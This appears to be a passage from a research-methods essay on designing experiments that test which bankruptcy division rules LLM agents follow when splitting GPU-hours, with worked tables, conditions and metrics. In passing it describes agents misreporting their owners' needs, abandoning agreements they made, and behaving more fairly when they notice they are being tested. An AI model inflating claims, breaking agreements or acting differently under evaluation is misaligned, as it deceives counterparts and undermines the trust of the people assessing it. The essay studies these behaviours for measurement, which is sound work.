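- If E lies strictly between a and b, only the smaller claimant concedes anything, and the Talmud award is a/2. CEA gives more, because it gives either E/2 or a. CEL gives less, because (E + a − b)/2 is below a/2 whenever E is below b.

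The proportional award, aE/(a + b), is always below the CEA award and above the CEL award. It is above the CEL award because the smaller claimant bears less than half the deficit under the proportional rule, but bears half of it or loses its whole claim under CEL. The proportional award can therefore equal only the Talmud award. When E lies between the claims, the two are equal only if E is half the sum of the claims.

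All four rules therefore give different divisions exactly when the estate lies strictly between the two claims and is not half their sum. Distinguishing CEA from an equal split also requires the smaller claim to be less than half the estate. Otherwise both give each agent E/2.

The table shows the smaller claimant's award in four problems.

| Estate | Claims | Equal split | CEA | Proportional | Talmud | CEL |
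|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 and 120 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 180 | 40 and 200 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 80 | 40 and 120 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 130 | 40 and 120 | 65 | 40 | 32.5 | 25 | 25 |

The first two problems pass. An estate of 80 fails because it is half the sum of the claims and twice the smaller claim, so the rules give only three distinct answers. An estate of 130 fails because it exceeds both claims, which makes the Talmud rule and CEL agree.

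Even a problem that passes can't identify an agent's rule by itself. In the first problem, an agent that gives A 25 hours may be dividing in proportion, splitting the difference between CEA and CEL, or following a relative of the Talmud rule. Zumer and colleagues describe a family of such rules, which switch from equal awards to equal losses at a fraction θ of each claim. In the first problem, these rules give A 40θ hours for any θ from 0.25 to 1, so each award from 10 to 40 hours fits some rule in the family. The second problem helps because the proportional award rises from 25 to 30, while splitting the difference and the rule with θ = 0.625 both still give 25.

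Experimenters who want more problems can generate them at random and keep those in which the rules give very different awards. Cappelen and colleagues similarly simulated how strongly the rules' awards would correlate before they fixed the sizes of their estates. Some problems should also use numbers that aren't round. With an estate of 103 and claims of 43 and 127, the proportional award to the smaller claimant is about 26, which an agent is unlikely to reach by picking a round number.

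### The conditions

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Role | impartial divider; A's or B's agent decides alone; the agents negotiate |
| Agent's own claim | small; large |
| Kind of claim | debt; need; want; bare request |
| Evidence | usage logs confirm the figures; nothing confirms them |
| Framing | hand out 100 hours; cut 60 hours from the claims |
| Claimants | two; three |
| Models | same on both sides; different |
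| Owner's instruction | none; "get as many hours as you can use" |

A test should change the agent's role and as little else as possible. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) provides a model. Agents split ten points between two others, and in one version they could also keep points for themselves. This change had a larger effect than any other factor in the study. A role in which one party's agent decides alone is useful because it separates loyalty from bargaining. If A's agent takes 40 hours for A when it decides alone but settles for 25 in a negotiation, the difference comes from the negotiation.

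Each role also needs a version without claims. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to divide money between themselves and a recipient with no say. Most models typically gave away half, whereas people in such experiments give away about 28% on average. An equal split may therefore be a model's default when it has no other basis for dividing the money. The change in an agent's split when claims are added is more informative than the split alone.

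Calling a claim a need rather than a debt can also change how much benefit a model attributes to each hour. If the prompt says that an agent needs 120 hours, a model may treat 119 hours as worthless, which is unlikely if the agent is owed 120 hours. Every version of the prompt should therefore state that each hour is equally beneficial up to the full claim. Jobs that require a minimum number of hours to be of any use can have a separate version.

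Combining all the versions would give 768 conditions, some of them meaningless because an impartial divider has no claim of its own. A more practical plan has two stages. In the first, a model acts as an impartial divider in the 16 combinations of kind, evidence and framing. Einwiller and colleagues used ten neutral wordings of each task and repeated each wording ten times. Doing the same here would give 1,600 answers per model.

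The second stage is negotiation, with 16 combinations of kind, evidence and instruction. Each combination needs four arrangements, so that each agent represents A half the time and speaks first half the time. With eight negotiations per arrangement, each pair of models needs 512. This is feasible, since *When LLM Agents Negotiate* crossed three factors in the same way and ran 2,160 negotiations with nine models. Three-claimant problems can follow for the conditions that affect the results.

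Results from pairs of the same model do not reliably predict results from mixed pairs. In the project game of Yao and colleagues, when interests conflicted most, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 64% of the best joint reward and two copies of GPT-5 mini earned 68%, while a pair with one of each earned 80%.

The fallback should stay at zero for both sides in all of these conditions and change only in a separate set of negotiations.

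### What to measure

Suppose A needs 40 hours but its agent states 60, B truthfully states 120, and they agree on 50 hours each. The *distance* of this split from a rule is the number of hours that must move from one claimant to the other to reach the rule's split. With three or more claimants, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between actual and prescribed awards. Dividing the distance by the estate makes problems of different sizes comparable.

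| Rule | A's award, true claims | Distance | A's award, stated claims | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| CEA | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Proportional | 25 | 25 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Talmud | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| CEL | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

The agents split equally and ignored what each needed if we judge them by the true claims, but they may have correctly applied CEA to stated claims that included a false figure. Experimenters therefore need to measure both distances and how much each agent inflates its claim (here, 50% for A).

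*Waste* is the number of hours nobody can use, and *unmet need* is the number of hours the agents still need. This deal has a waste of 10 hours and an unmet need of 70, while any admissible split has a waste of 0 and an unmet need of 60. If talks fail, all 100 hours are wasted and the unmet need is 160. Averaging only over completed deals would hide such failures.

The *rate of agreement* must accompany the other measures, but it reveals little by itself. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models negotiated a price with a simulated counterpart. Twelve closed at least 95% of the deals that could benefit both sides, yet their share of the available gain ranged from 52% to 69%. Two agents that fail to divide the GPU-hours may have lost track of the talks rather than held rival norms. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), agents bargained over regulations for up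 to 15 turns. They failed to agree in 314 of 315 negotiations without structured notes, but agreed in most when they kept short notes on concessions and open issues. Hand-coded agents also agreed in most runs under the same rules. Running scripted agents first would show that agreement is reachable, and every agent should get the same kind of notebook.

*Losses to an exploitative counterpart* are hard to measure when the counterpart is another language model, because its behaviour varies too. TERMS-Bench solves this by having code decide the counterpart's every offer and acceptance, while a language model only puts those decisions into words. All the tested models face the same counterparts, including an adversarial one against which most of them earned the least.

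For the GPU-hours, B's agent could follow one script that has it request the proportional share and explain why, and another that has it demand 90 hours and never move. If A's agent gets 25 hours against the first script and 10 against the second, it loses 15 hours to the stubborn demand. Accepting 10 hours isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because 10 are better than none. In a third script, B's agent could claim a need that B doesn't have, which would test whether A's agent asks for evidence.

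TERMS-Bench also includes cases in which no deal can benefit both sides, to see whether agents walk away. Fallbacks of 40 hours for A and 70 for B would create such a case here, because they add up to more than 100. An agent for A that still accepts 25 hours has either misread its fallback or put a norm above its owner's interest.

### Estimating a mixture of rules

A model will rarely give the same answer every time, and the average answer can be misleading. Suppose an impartial divider answers the 100-hour problem 20 times, giving A 25 hours in 12 answers, 30 in two and 40 in six. The average is 30, which is also the award under a guaranteed minimum of 20 hours with proportional division of the rest, but only two of the 20 answers gave that award.

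The random utility model that Cappelen and colleagues used for human arbitrators handles this better. For simplicity, suppose the only candidates are the proportional rule and CEA, and answers scatter around the amount m that the agent's rule prescribes, with a standard deviation of 5 hours. In their formula, this corresponds to γ = 4 for an estate of 100. An answer y then has weight e^(−(y − m)²/50) under that rule.

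| Answer | Number | Weight, proportional (m = 25) | Weight, CEA (m = 40) | Probability that it was proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 30 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 82% |
| 40 | 6 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1% |

The probabilities in the last column are calculated as if the two rules were equally common. They add up to 13.6 proportional answers out of 20, or 68%. Repeating the calculation with 68% and 32% as the starting shares, and continuing until the shares stop changing, gives about 70% proportional and 30% CEA.

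A real analysis would also estimate the amount of noise, and its list of candidates would include all four classical rules, the plain equal split and a guaranteed minimum. It should also include proportional division after cutting B's claim to the size of the estate, which gives A 28.6 hours. Many of these candidates give similar divisions, so a single problem can't separate them and the estimate has to use all the problems at once.

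Some replies will fit no rule. If the model once gives A all 100 hours, fitting that reply would require assuming far more noise in every answer. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), which estimates such mixtures for human players, adds a *tremble*, a small fixed chance of a random choice. This keeps one absurd reply from distorting the rest of the estimate.

For the human arbitrators, the shares were shares of individuals. A model's 70% share for the proportional rule may instead mean that it chooses between two rules at random, or that seven of the ten wordings always produce proportional answers and three always produce CEA. Estimating the share separately for each wording would show which. Because answers may depend on the wording, confidence intervals should come from resampling whole wordings, not single answers.

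As a rough guide, if awards to A have a standard deviation of 10 hours, 30 independent runs fix the average to within about 3.6 hours, which is just enough to distinguish an average of 25 hours from one of 20. Recording the size of each award requires far fewer runs than recording only who did better. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calculates that detecting a modest difference in skill from win rates alone takes at least 356 games per pair of models.

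### Testing the axioms directly

An agent might follow a rule that isn't on the list, so general properties such as consistency are worth testing too. A consistency test needs three claimants. Suppose they claim 40, 80 and 120 hours from an estate of 150 hours.

| Rule | Claim 40 | Claim 80 | Claim 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CEA | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Proportional | 25 | 50 | 75 |
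| Talmud | 20 | 45 | 85 |
| CEL | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Random arrival | 25 | 45 | 80 |

After the agent answers, the experimenter adds up the hours it gave to the claimants of 40 and 120. A fresh copy of the agent then divides that total between these two claimants alone. A consistent agent repeats its earlier awards. An agent that followed the random arrival rule would change its division of the 105 hours from 25 and 80 to 20 and 85. Even a consistent agent's answers vary, so the experimenter should compare any change with how much the answers vary when the same question is repeated.

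Checking each pair's awards against the contested garment rule would need no further question, but it tests only for the Talmud rule.

The framing condition tests self-duality. An agent that equalises whatever it is asked to hand out gives A 40 hours when it divides hours, but leaves A with 10 when it divides cuts. An agent that actually prefers CEA gives A 40 both times. The test for composition up has the agent divide 60 hours and then another 40 that it did not expect. Of the four rules, only the Talmud rule gives A a different total this way than when all 100 hours are divided at once.

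### What could distort the results

The three widows and the contested garment appear in many textbooks, so a model may reproduce the Mishna's numbers without applying its principle. One check is to test the model on both the original problem and a disguised version about servers or medicine, with the widows' figures multiplied by 1.3. For an estate of 260 and claims of 130, 260 and 390, the Talmud rule gives 65, 97.5 and 97.5. If a model gives 50, 75 and 75 for the original but departs from the rule in the disguised version, it has probably memorised the original answer.

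The disguise has to be thorough. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised simple games such as noughts and crosses without changing their structure. Models often recognised the original game under the milder disguises but much less often under the heavier ones. They played about equally well either way, so recognition doesn't prove a model depends on its memory.

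The wording of a game can change how an agent plays it. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and wrote this instruction as prose, as a list or as a table. The format alone changed GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by up to 76 percentage points, but changed another model's by only one point. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more of a sum in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin". A result for one model in one wording therefore supports almost no general conclusion. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) suggests presenting each game in several ways, including a bare table of payoffs, cooperative and competitive stories, and arbitrary labels.

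Giving agents a menu of splits can also change their answers. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced open answers with multiple choice and found significant changes in 11 of 20 comparisons. They recommend open answers where possible. A menu is still useful as a separate condition, because it shows whether an agent recognises a split that it didn't come up with in an open answer.

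*Arithmetic and formatting errors.* A model that gives A 27 hours may have miscalculated an award of 25. Wang and colleagues recommend comprehension questions. Here, the experimenter could ask how many hours B is short if A gets 30. The experimenter can also give the model each rule's formula and check whether it computes the award correctly. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, scores computational accuracy separately from the deals.

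The scoring software also needs checking. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) replicated a well-known negotiation benchmark. In its runs, most supposed leaks of secret scores happened because an agent left out a formatting tag and the software published its private notes. The software also replaced unreadable final proposals with the last readable one, which inflated the results. A claims experiment should count unreadable replies separately and never guess what the agent meant.

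*Awareness of being tested.* A model may behave more fairly than usual if it notices that it is being tested, and a problem in which agents A and B share 100 units looks like a test. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) limits such cues by withholding the name of the condition, the length of the run and the benchmark figures from its agents. An experimenter could go further and place the division inside a longer scheduling task with realistic logs. If the splits differ from those in the bare version, the realistic task is the better guide to how deployed agents behave. Matching splits don't rule out an effect of awareness, since the model may recognise both versions as tests.

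A model may say that it favours proportional division and then split equally. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles that models state in general from those their choices reveal in concrete cases. An experimenter can test for this difference by asking one copy of the model which rule is fair, asking another to divide the hours, and measuring how far that division is from the one the stated rule would give.

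The gap between the preferences an agent states and the choices it makes depends partly on which answers the test allows. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that stated preferences predicted forced choices much better when models could answer the general question neutrally. When models could also stay neutral in the concrete cases, many nearly always did, and the correlation fell to about zero or below. A test should therefore allow "no preference" as an answer to the general question but require a number when the agent divides the resource.

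Agents can also break agreements they make in conversation, so only the binding choice should count as the split. In Yao and colleagues' game, 15.7% of rounds failed because the two orders together exceeded the supply. According to a model's labels of the transcripts, an agent had abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of those failed rounds.

An experimenter who can choose among many wordings, models and candidate rules can find support for almost any norm. Deck and colleagues call it "translation hacking" when someone tunes the design of an agent experiment until it gives the desired result. The best protection is to publish the problems, conditions and list of rules before collecting data.

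### What would count against each hypothesis

The earlier experiments could not distinguish between several explanations because those explanations predicted the same splits. The following results, if they hold across wordings, would be evidence against those explanations.

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The agent divides in proportion to claims | A's award stays at 25 when the problem changes from 100 hours (claims 40 and 120) to 180 hours (40 and 200) |
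| It follows CEA | A gets 10 hours when the agent divides cuts |
| It follows CEL | A gets some hours when the estate is only 60 |
| It follows the Talmud rule | A's award rises as the estate grows from 60 to 100 (it should stay at 20) |
| It holds a norm of equal amounts | Equal splits disappear when logs confirm unequal needs |
| It splits equally out of ignorance | Equal splits continue after both agents have seen those logs |
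| It splits equally as a shortcut | Equal splits continue when a menu offers the other divisions ready-made |
| Bargaining power determines the split | The split stays the same when the fallback changes and the claims don't |
| The kind of claim matters | Debts, needs, wants and requests produce the same mixture of rules |

Some of these results need a control, because an agent might keep choosing equal splits from a menu out of habit rather than principle. Albayaydh and Zhao designed a task that can help. Two agents divide two goods, 100 units of each, and each agent values a different good twice as highly. Halving both goods yields a joint value of 300, while giving each agent its preferred good yields 400 and makes both better off. An agent that still halves both goods isn't protecting anyone's fair share, so its equal splits of GPU-hours would be weak evidence of a norm.

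A model may also have no division norm. If its awards vary more between equivalent wordings of the same problem than between debts and needs or between small and large claims, and follow no rule as the estate changes, then naming the nearest rule would be misleading. An owner could predict such an agent's splits only by testing it with the exact prompt it will use.
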